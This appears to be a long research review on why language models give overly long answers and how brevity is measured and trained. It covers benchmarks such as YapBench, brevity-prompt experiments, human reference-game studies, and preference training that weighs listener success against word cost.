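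The main rival explanation of length bias is that longer answers carry more information. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) argues that this is mostly why they win, and measures information by how unpredictable the answer is given the prompt. Singhal and colleagues also grant that rewarding length may be legitimate for this reason. But the measure ignores whether the reader wants the information, so an irrelevant fact about Jupiter counts as much as the one the reader asked for. The explanation also doesn't account for why Llama and Gemini preferred answers lengthened only with filler. It fits GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 better, since they rewarded completeness but not padding.

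### Padding when unsure

Uncertainty also makes models use more words than needed, sometimes even when the prompt asks for brevity. *Verbosity ≠ Veracity* (Zhang, Das and Zhang, 2024) tested 14 models on questions whose correct answers were at most three words long. The prompt told them to answer as concisely as possible, with a single phrase if they could, and any response of more than three tokens counted as verbose. GPT-4o's responses were verbose 29% of the time on average and 50% of the time on questions about books and films. The least verbose model, Llama 3 70B, was verbose 14% of the time.

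The extra text took several forms. Asked how large a data set was, one model replied "It is very large" instead of giving the number, 3,029. Asked which costumes some teenagers had to wear, another listed "Pig, donkey, rabbit", though the answer was bunny costumes. Others repeated the question or added unneeded details and formatting.

Verbose responses were also less accurate. Zhang and colleagues measured how much of the correct answer each response contained, which favors longer responses because each extra word might match the answer. Even so, concise responses scored 12 points higher on average. In four models they examined more closely, longer responses were also associated with greater uncertainty.

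Uncertainty may lead a model to say more than is needed. One informative word is the most likely start of the answer when a model is confident, but when it is unsure, the probability is spread over more words, and a safe but empty opening such as "The average" can become the most likely. That opening can't end a sentence, so the model has to keep going.

The experiment doesn't show that extra words cause errors, because hard questions could produce both long responses and wrong ones. If uncertainty causes the extra words, a length penalty may shorten a response without making it more likely to be right, and could remove a clue that the model was guessing. Zhang and colleagues instead passed a question to a stronger model whenever the first response was verbose. Using Mistral 7B first and GPT-4o when needed cut the share of verbose responses to 16%, below the rate of either model alone.

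### Measuring the excess

In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) test how much chatbots overrun when a short answer is enough. Their benchmark, YapBench, has 304 prompts: 60 unclear messages such as "42" or "help", 126 factual questions such as which planet is the largest, and 118 requests for a single line of code. They wrote a minimal answer to each prompt ("Jupiter", for example) and counted how many more characters a model's reply used. A model's YapIndex is its median excess for each kind of prompt, averaged over the three kinds.

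They tested 76 models, counting only the text a user would see and leaving out any separate reasoning. These are some of the results, with the excess in characters:

| Model | Unclear message | Factual question | Line of code | YapIndex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 22.7 |
| GLM-4.7 | 138.5 | 58.5 | 2 | 66.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 217.5 | 50.5 | 23 | 97.0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 27 | 263 | 4 | 98.0 |
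| GPT-5 | 272.5 | 8.5 | 21 | 100.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 283.5 | 130 | 441.5 | 285.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 391 | 195.5 | 1,033 | 539.8 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,199.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 | 1,427 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, had the lowest score. Newer models were slightly more verbose, but the correlation with release date was only 0.21 across the 57 models with known dates. Release date accounts for about 4% of the variation, and with so few models the trend could easily be chance. Within the GLM family, the score fell from 1,427 for GLM-4.5 to 931 for GLM-4.6 and 66 for GLM-4.7, so making models more capable doesn't have to make them more verbose.

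All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer versions have replaced them. The more recent *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), by a company that sells data curation, cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that average output on benchmark questions has grown about 2.2-fold a year for non-reasoning models and about fivefold for reasoning models. This doesn't contradict YapBench's weak trend, because the benchmark questions are harder than YapBench's and the totals for reasoning models include their reasoning as well as their answers.

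According to the same paper, OpenAI lets customers set how much its models reason, and moving from medium to high raises output by about 1.6 times. But this setting does not directly control the length of the reply. On YapBench, turning reasoning on barely changed the visible replies of GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5, but it tripled the excess length for Qwen-Plus and halved it for DeepSeek V3.2.

YapBench has serious weaknesses as a measure of efficiency. It doesn't check correctness, because Borisov and colleagues assume that any modern model can answer such easy prompts. The best possible score is zero, so a model that returned a blank reply to every prompt would come first. The choice of minimal answer is also a matter of judgment. Borisov and colleagues dropped or rewrote prompts on which they kept disagreeing, but they acknowledge that there is no universal standard for the right length.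 They plan to add tasks where detail helps, to avoid rewarding models for saying too little.

The prompts were also sent without a system prompt, the hidden instructions that a company usually adds in its chat product, so the scores may not reflect the responses that users of those products see.

### Whether models can tell what is surplus

An assistant might add surplus text because it can't recognize it as surplus, or because training has rewarded adding it. *Are BabyLMs Deaf to Gricean Maxims?* (Askari, Zarrieß and colleagues, 2025) tests recognition with 2,250 short dialogues modeled on a test for children. In one, both answers to "Who is your best friend?" name a friend, but one adds "He goes to my school" and the other adds "He wears clothes". Other items contrast a useful answer with an uninformative one, such as preferring one's tea "in a cup". A model passes an item if it gives the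 better answer a higher probability per token.

| Tested | Uninformative answers | Redundant answers |
|---|---|---|
| Models trained on up to 10 million words | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Models trained on up to 100 million words | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| OLMo-1B, trained on 3 trillion tokens | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Children aged about six or seven | 0.58 | 0.78 |

Guessing would score 0.5, and the smallest models did no better. OLMo-1B, which is still tiny by current standards, did better than the children on both. The comparison with children is rough, since there were only eight of them, and they listened to puppets instead of comparing probabilities. Askari and colleagues did not test chat assistants. Still, if ordinary pretraining teaches a model this small to prefer an informative answer, a large assistant's surplus words probably have another cause.

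In one YapBench example, the prompt was just "1". DeepSeek V3.2 wrote in its reasoning that it could ask for clarification, but then decided to offer facts about the number to be "helpful and engaging". Borisov and colleagues interpret such replies as a habit of responding at length rather than a lack of knowledge.

Judging how much to say is harder in open-ended conversation. Pawar, Masud and colleagues (2026), in *Not What, But How*, had a small Llama model decide whether answers to questions from Reddit followed Grice's maxims. For Quantity, two human annotators accepted its verdicts 71% and 82% of the time, compared with 94% and 92% for Quality. A reward based on such a judge would often be wrong about whether an answer said the right amount.

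### Asking for brevity

If chat assistants say more than is needed out of habit, an instruction might stop them. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) ran 31 models on 1,485 problems and found 115 on which small models did better than large ones. Hakim then gave those 115 problems to three small and four large models, with either the standard prompt, a request for a brief answer, or a request for the answer alone. The responses include any steps the model writes out.

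| Prompt | Median tokens, large models | Accuracy, large models |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 197 | 40.2% |
| Brief | 78 | 66.5% |
| Answer only | 57 | 61.7% |

When the small models were asked to be brief, their scores fell about three points from 84.4%. Hakim concludes that writing more leads large models to make errors. Scores were lower in the answer-only condition than in the brief one, which suggests that some written reasoning was useful.

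The gain is probably much smaller than it looks. The 115 problems were ones that large models tended to get wrong, so almost any change to the prompt would likely improve their score. Even if the full gain were real, 26 points on 7.7% of the problems would add only about two points overall. Hakim calls the narrowing of the gap between large and small models an upper bound, because the large models chosen were especially prone to the problem.

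The prompts also differed in the answer format they requested. For multiple-choice questions, the brief prompt asked for a letter and one sentence of explanation, while the standard prompt didn't ask for a letter. The program marked a response wrong if it couldn't find a letter, so some of the improvement may come from answers that were easier to mark. In the reading comprehension test, where the standard prompt already asked for only "Yes" or "No", the gap between large and small models did not shrink (23.5 points against 24.3). Hakim's explanation is that elaboration helps on those questions because they require combining several sentences of a passage.

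*Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* reports a similar pattern in small models that read images. One trained on concise data averaged about 30 tokens per response and 69.1% accuracy, while Qwen3.5-4B, a rival of the same size, used 1,284 tokens and scored 70.4%. General wordiness did not improve accuracy, but written-out reasoning still helped on some kinds of task. The company behind the paper has a commercial interest in the result, but that is unlikely to account for such a large difference in length.

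### When a longer answer is better

These findings show that many answers contain words a particular reader doesn't need. Whether the answers are too long depends on who else might read them and what happens if those readers need more.

Suppose a ten-word answer is enough for 70% of the people who ask a question, and the other 30% need 40 more words. An assistant that can't tell them apart has two options. If it always gives the full answer, everyone reads the extra 40 words. If it gives the short one, three people in ten have to ask again, which takes some effort f (measured in words of reading), and then read the 40 words anyway. The short answer is better on average when

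0.3 × (f + 40) < 40

that is, when asking again takes less effort than reading about 93 words. In a chat window it usually does. For someone reading a printed leaflet, or a user who doesn't realize that anything is missing, there is no second question. The short answer then fails 30% of readers, and the full one is better whenever the cost weight λ is below 0.3 ÷ 40, or 0.0075 per word.

YapBench's prompts include a case like this. When asked for the largest desert in the world, Gemini 3 Pro answered Antarctica and explained that scientists define a desert by its low rainfall and snowfall. Many people expect the Sahara, so without the explanation some would take the correct answer for a mistake. The response then listed the three largest deserts, which is harder to justify. A count of excess characters penalizes the explanation and the list at the same rate.

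Borisov and colleagues cite research in which people preferred simple explanations for simple events and longer ones only when the subject required them. Chatbot Arena votes are weaker evidence of what readers need, because voters choose between two answers without having to act on either. Someone who will follow the answer exactly, such as a patient checking a dose, may want the extra sentence that a voter finds tedious.

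## Training models on both success and cost

An assistant answering a stranger has to guess how much to say. In a longer conversation it can judge this better, because the earlier turns show what the reader has understood. People use this evidence to say less and still get their meaning across. Most language models don't, but several research groups have trained models to do so.

### How people come to say less

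Krauss and Weinheimer reported in 1964 that partners in a repeated reference game shorten their descriptions. A speaker might first describe a shape as an upside-down martini glass in a wire stand and eventually call it "martini".

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, measured the effect in eight pairs of Stanford students. The partners sat on either side of a screen with identical sets of 12 tangrams, figures made by arranging seven simple shapes. The speaker described the figures in order so that the listener could lay them out the same way, and both could talk as much as they liked. They completed six blocks, or passes through all the figures, with a new order each time.

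Speakers used an average of 41 words per figure in the first block and eight in the sixth, and their turns fell from 3.7 per figure to about one. One speaker first described a figure as a person ice skating with two arms stuck out in front, and ended up calling it "The ice skater." Only 2% of the placements were wrong, so the pairs saved words without losing accuracy. *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation* (Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark, 1992) describes a pair who used 54 words for one figure in the first block, 11 in the third and four in the sixth.

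The savings came from agreement between the partners as well as from having fewer figures to tell apart. In the first block, speakers used about 4.6 fewer words for each successive figure, presumably because each placement left the listener with fewer candidates. In the sixth block, the drop was only 0.4 words per figure. By then the partners had names that worked however many figures remained.

Hawkins, Frank and Goodman (2019), in *Characterizing the dynamics of learning in repeated reference games*, repeated the experiment over the internet and analyzed 83 pairs, who typed instead of speaking. Each of the 12 tangrams came up once in each of six blocks, and after every trial the speaker saw which one the listener had clicked. Listeners chose wrongly on more than a fifth of the trials in the first block, but most pairs made almost no mistakes by the last. Three quarters of the listeners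 typed at least one message in the first block, often a question such as "is it standing?", compared with 4% in the last.

Speakers shortened their description of a tangram more if the listener had identified it correctly the last time it came up. A mistake about one tangram didn't make speakers wordier about the next. A speaker who balances being understood against being brief should use more words for the tangrams that have caused mistakes.

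People also choose what to cut. Speakers dropped over 90% of their pronouns, conjunctions and articles between the first and last blocks but only 59% of their nouns. The dropped words tended to come from the same phrase, so the little words mostly disappeared along with a whole clause or modifier. A length penalty can produce a similar change in a model by stripping words like "the" from sentences that otherwise stay the same. The most distinctive word in a speaker's first description, the one used for the fewest other tangrams, was still there at the end 24% to 31% of the time, compared with less than 7% for a word chosen at random.

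Different pairs settled on different names for the same tangram, and those names worked only for the people who had agreed on them. *From partners to populations* notes that overhearers who missed the start of a game often can't understand the final messages.

### Models without special training

Hua and Artzi (2024), in *Talk Less, Interact Better*, tested whether models shorten their descriptions as people do. Five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, described sets of four similar photographs over six blocks, with GPT-4 as the listener. The researchers tried four sets of instructions, each more explicit than the last:

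| Instructions | What the models did |
|---|---|
| Rules of the game only | None shortened its messages, and three wrote longer ones as the game went on |
| Also follow Grice's maxim of Quantity | GPT-4 and Claude shortened their messages, GPT-4 much less than people do |
| Also make messages shorter and shorter | GPT-4, Gemini and Claude shortened their messages but kept introducing new words |
| Also reuse words from earlier messages | The same three shortened their messages and kept the wording stable |

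A listener who has learned that "red jacket" means a certain photograph has to work out again which photograph is meant if the speaker switches to "man by the fence". Hua and Artzi therefore measure the word novelty rate, which counts the words a speaker has added or replaced since last describing the same item, but not the words dropped. A convention should be short and have a low novelty rate.

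Those models are now several generations old, but newer ones do the same. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026), pairs of people, pairs of GPT-5 models and mixed pairs played with ten tangrams over five blocks, taking turns as speaker.

| Pair | Words per message | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 20 at first, 6 at the end | 81% at first, 93% at the end |
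| Two copies of GPT-5 | 58 at first, 56 at the end | 56% at first, 99% by the fourth block |
| A person and GPT-5 | about 30 at the end | 54% at first, about 70% at the end |

The GPT-5 pairs learned from the game, since they reused each other's wording and were almost perfect by the end. But they never used what they learned to shorten their descriptions. The mixed pairs did worst, partly because people mostly described the figures with analogies such as "the ice skater", while GPT-5 mostly described their geometry.

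Jones and colleagues then told GPT-5 to use analogies, keep its messages very short and shorten them as the game went on. Messages in the mixed pairs became as short as those between people, and accuracy improved somewhat but remained well below that of human pairs. Messages therefore need to be short in a way that the particular listener can follow.

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, found an even less favorable result when partners conversed freely about pictures of baskets. Two copies of GPT-5.2 used about three times as many words as human pairs. Over four blocks, the models' accuracy fell from 92% to 77%, while human pairs' accuracy rose from 80% to over 90%.

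The results of these two experiments seemed to conflict on whether models can coordinate at all, so a team with members from both ran a comparison. Zeng, Paige and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication*, used the baskets again, with five blocks, and paired each model with itself. One prompt included advice to be concise but informative, while the other explicitly told the speaker to make its descriptions as short as possible and shorten them over time.

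With the general advice, pairs of GPT-5.2 averaged 1,251 words per block and pairs of GPT-5.5, the newest model at the time, averaged 710. The explicit order cut these word counts by 63% and 76%, respectively. GPT-5.5's descriptions shrank from about five words per basket in the first block to under three in the last, and the pairs still placed 97.5% of the baskets correctly. GPT-5.2 also shortened its descriptions but got only 92.5% right in the last block. In some of the less accurate games, pairs had settled on labels such as "dark round basket" that could fit several baskets.

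The two prompts also differed in output format and rules for interaction, so the instruction to shorten may not account for the whole difference. Still, the models could write short, stable descriptions and did not do so when given only the principle. An instruction to shorten also has the drawback that it applies whether or not the listener has understood, whereas people shorten a description less after a mistake.

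### Learning from television scripts

Hua and colleagues took their preference pairs from 2,000 television scripts, using a program that finds repeated mentions of the same thing. They made two kinds of pairs, one of which, with about 11,000 pairs, covered later mentions and used the script's short form as the preferred version.

Those pairs alone could teach a model to always be brief, so another 10,000 pairs covered first mentions. In these, the preferred version was the full description and the rejected one was the short form from later in the script. Together, the pairs reward the model for saying less only when the listener has earlier context to rely on.

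Hua and colleagues also trained the models to write a special marker before every repeated mention, so that a model determines whether it is mentioning something again before it generates the words. When the two versions in a pair differ by a single phrase, as they often do, ordinary DPO can lower the probability of both. The researchers therefore chose a related method that directly raises the probability of the preferred version and lowers that of the rejected one.

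They tested the trained models on their game with the names of everyday objects, which the models had never seen in training. Each object came up six times, and GPT-4o-mini was the listener. Over the game, Google's Gemma-2-9B shortened its messages from 42.1 characters to 31.0 (26%), and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B from 48.4 to 41.6 (14%). People got down to 17.3 characters. Before this training, the models had often lengthened their messages. The trained models began slightly less accurate than the originals but nearly caught up by the end.

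That human figure is a benchmark only for people who form conventions. It leaves out the 35.5% of participants who kept changing their wording, some of them because they thought the instructions required it.

The other test was closer to what an assistant does. The model had to complete a reply to someone asking about a document on a subject such as social security or motor vehicles. In all 481 cases, the human agent had used a shorter phrase for something already mentioned. GPT-4o judged which phrase was more concise. The trained Gemma beat its original version in 121 cases and lost in 45, with most of the rest tied. Against the human agents, the trained version won 109 and lost 97, while the original won 88 and lost 130.

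The judge did not check whether the person asking would have understood. When the trained model used fewer words than the human agent, it may have been more efficient or too brief, and the test counts both as a win. The training did little harm to scores on a general benchmark, which rose by 0.2 points for Gemma and fell by 0.8 for Llama.

This training uses neither a listener nor a word count. Hua and colleagues say that their models learn to match the data better, but don't weigh cost against usefulness as people do. The method therefore depends on scriptwriters having already balanced the two well. It also teaches models only to shorten their descriptions. Speakers sometimes need to return to a fuller description when the listener is confused, which Hua and colleagues leave for later work.

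### Training on simulated games

Vaduguru and colleagues put the listener into the training. They generated all their preference pairs from games between two models:

1. The program picks four similar images and shows them to a speaker model and a listener model.
2. Given a target and the trials so far, the speaker writes four descriptions, and the listener guesses from each one separately.
3. The program turns the results into preference pairs, ranking by success and then brevity.
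4. The program picks one of the four descriptions at random, adds it and the listener's guess to the history, and moves on to the next target.

A game lasts 20 trials, so each image comes up five times. The researchers simulated 500 games with photographs and 400 with tangrams, then trained the speaker on the pairs using a method closely related to DPO that includes a KL term. The speaker was the base version of Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google. The listener was a separate copy of the same model, kept fixed during training.

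They took care not to give away the behavior they hoped to see. The prompt included an example game to show the format, but the game described no image more than once, and its descriptions were captions by people who had not seen the other images. They trained the listener on games assembled from similar captions. During play, the listener saw the images a second time in a shuffled order, so it couldn't find the answer just by matching a repeated phrase to its earlier letter.

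The method needs no recordings of people playing repeated games. The tangram version did need some human data, because the base model couldn't describe tangrams distinctly. The researchers first trained the model's vision component on descriptions people had written in other reference games, taken out of order so that they showed no shortening.

### Why descriptions get shorter during a game

Every preference pair compares descriptions of the same target at the same point in the same game, so the model is never directly trained to make a fifth description shorter than a first. Descriptions get shorter because the listener can understand less explicit ones once it has seen the earlier trials.

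Suppose the speaker often writes both a ten-word description, which always works, and a three-word one, which works in 40% of games when an image first comes up and in 90% when it comes up for the fourth time. The short description is better whenever the listener understands it, so it loses 60% of its comparisons with the long one at the first mention and wins 90% at the fourth. The speaker's input includes the history, so training can teach the speaker to write the long description when the history is empty and the short one otherwise.

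Hua and Artzi's listener tests show how much a history can help. They gave GPT-4 the messages that human speakers had written over six blocks. When GPT-4 read each message on its own, its accuracy fell from 87.5% in the first block to 83.8% in the last, as the messages became shorter. When it could also read the earlier trials and the photographs kept the same labels throughout, it reached 100%. Some of that gain may come from matching phrases to labels without looking at the pictures, a shortcut that Vaduguru and colleagues blocked by shuffling.

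The same arithmetic shows that the training trades accuracy for brevity. Within one trial, a misunderstood description never wins a comparison, but the speaker has to choose its words before it knows whether the listener will understand them. Across many games, a short description that the listener understands more than half the time wins most of its comparisons, even against a long one that never fails. A developer who needs a higher success rate would have to count a description as understood only if it works for several listeners, or only if one listener is very sure.

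The method can reward only descriptions that the speaker writes. If the base model never produced a short description late in a game, no pair could favor one. All the simulated games also came from the untrained speaker, so the histories in training contained its descriptions. In real games, the trained speaker has to build on a history of much shorter messages, and the tests with people show that it can.

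### Results with human listeners

The researchers recruited 125 people to play as listeners, 65 with photographs and 60 with tangrams. Each person played one game with the trained speaker and one with a comparison speaker, in random order and with different images. The comparison speaker was a version of the model trained either on success alone or without the special training. All the images were new to the models.

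| | Photographs | Tangrams |
|---|---|---|
| Message length over the game | 41% shorter | 29% shorter |
| Listener success over the game | 16% higher | 27% higher |
| Response time by the fourth repetition | 52% faster | 35% faster |

The figures for length and success compare the trained speaker with itself at the start of the game. The response times compare it with a model that does not adapt, at the same late stage of the game. The paper's abstract gives the gain in success on photographs as 15% instead of 16%.

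Response time runs from the moment the description appears until the listener clicks. It includes reading time, so part of the gain reflects shorter messages, which still benefits the listener. Vaduguru and colleagues measured response time late in the game so that listeners would already know the images and have seen how each speaker described them. Listeners responded reliably faster to the trained speaker than to every comparison speaker, including the one trained on success alone.

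The difference was clearer in the timings than in people's opinions of the models. In the photograph games, people rated all the models highly and had no clear preference. With tangrams, they preferred the trained speaker to the untrained one.

The speaker also kept its wording stable, and its word novelty rate was low and fell during the game. In one set of photographs, it stopped mentioning kites, which didn't distinguish the target from another image. In a tangram game, it dropped "with triangle tail" after the first few mentions, and the listener still chose correctly. Like people in the tangram experiments, it used a higher proportion of nouns, verbs and adjectives as its messages got shorter, although nobody had shown it how people do this.

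The researchers also collected 30 photograph games and 12 tangram games in which a person was the speaker. In nine of the photograph games and six of the tangram games, the speaker kept writing longer descriptions with new words instead of settling on stable wording. Listeners took longer to respond to these speakers. People therefore often form conventions, but not always, at least in paid online games.

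### Removing one of the two terms

The main evidence that training needs both success and cost comes from the versions trained on pairs ranked by only one of them.

When the speaker was trained on success alone, its messages became 7% longer over the game. Forming a convention involves both reusing and shortening earlier wording, but the speaker repeated whole messages without trimming them. GPT-5 pairs did much the same in the experiment by Jones and colleagues, where wording stabilized and accuracy approached 100% while messages stayed above 50 words. The goal of being understood seems to lead speakers to reuse wording, but they need a separate incentive to shorten it.

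Listeners chose correctly more often with the success-only speaker than with the speaker trained on both terms. The main model's brevity therefore reduced accuracy somewhat, as the arithmetic above would predict. The paper's introduction says that the success-only speaker also became more successful during the game, but the results section says that it didn't. The experiment shows that the rule produced both shorter messages and rising success, but not that it found the best balance between brevity and success.

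When trained on cost alone, the model wrote short messages, but the listener's accuracy in the photograph games fell nearly to chance (about 25% with four images). In those games, the researchers tested this version only with GPT-5-mini as the listener. On tangrams, where they used the listener model from training, accuracy also fell. This is unsurprising, since the easiest way to shorten a description is to leave out whatever identifies the target.

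They repeated the photograph experiment with Mistral's Pixtral-12B, again using GPT-5-mini as the listener. The pattern was the same but weaker, with messages shortening from 8.95 words to 7.74, or about 13%. They had tuned the training settings for Gemma but not for Pixtral, so the smaller effect may reflect less careful training rather than a limit of the model. The two experiments give stronger evidence that training shortens messages than they do about the size of the reduction.

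### From four images to ordinary conversation

Vaduguru and colleagues suggest that the same rewards could help models communicate in more complex tasks. The cost term should transfer easily, because a program can count the words in any message. The success term is harder to transfer, because it relied on a game with a known right answer.

Some 2026 work has moved partway. In Wright and Suhr's task, the target could be any object in a photograph, and VanderHoeven and colleagues scored instructions by the moves that followed. Both tasks still have a correct outcome that a program can check. For an explanation, the nearest equivalent would be a test on the content, but a speaker could leave out anything that isn't on the test, as in the example of the house in a noisy area. Vaduguru and colleagues warn of a similar risk when a model recommends a product.

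In the simulated games, the speaker's history was always with the current listener. Training can therefore teach the speaker that anything in the history is safe to abbreviate, which is true only while the partner stays the same. Hawkins, Frank and Goodman cite experiments in which people's shortened labels did not carry over to a new partner. An assistant that answers several people in one thread, or whose messages get forwarded, could easily write "on the patio" to someone who never received the address. A training game could include this case by replacing the listener halfway through.

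Another approach is to keep a separate model of each partner. *Continual Adaptation for Efficient Machine Communication* (Hawkins, Kwon and colleagues, 2019) gave a captioning model a few extra training steps after every trial, so that its parameters came to reflect how one person describes things. A KL term kept it from forgetting the rest of the language. The model also trained on the phrases inside each successful description. If "two men are sitting on a bench" worked, it learned that "two men" and "a bench" might work too, which prepared it for shorter messages. This ties each abbreviation to a person, but the developer has to maintain different parameters for every user. Vaduguru and colleagues' speaker adapts only by reading the history, so one model serves everyone.

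Twenty short trials fit easily in a model's context window, but months of conversation with a user may not. Over that time, the speaker would also have to know which earlier agreements the user still remembers. The experiments didn't test forgetting, because a game takes only a few minutes.

In the tests by Vaduguru and colleagues, the model always described and the person always clicked. Jones and colleagues point out this limit, and in their own two-way games, people paired with GPT-5 failed to reach human accuracy even with short messages. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because GPT-5 was only prompted, not trained, and its games had ten figures instead of four. Still, the result suggests that a model trained as a speaker might struggle to adopt names that the person proposes. Pairs of the same model trained together may also agree too easily, since they start out interpreting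 things the same way.

In a conversation, the cost also includes the listener's words. When GPT-5.2 was the listener in the basket games, it typically confirmed each placement by repeating the whole description, while people wrote "got it" or "done". A penalty on only the speaker's words would not count this repetition, and it could reward a speaker for being vague and leaving the listener to ask questions. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs treated a reference as the joint work of both partners. A reward based on this view would subtract the words of both, so a one-line answer followed by four questions would count as a long message.
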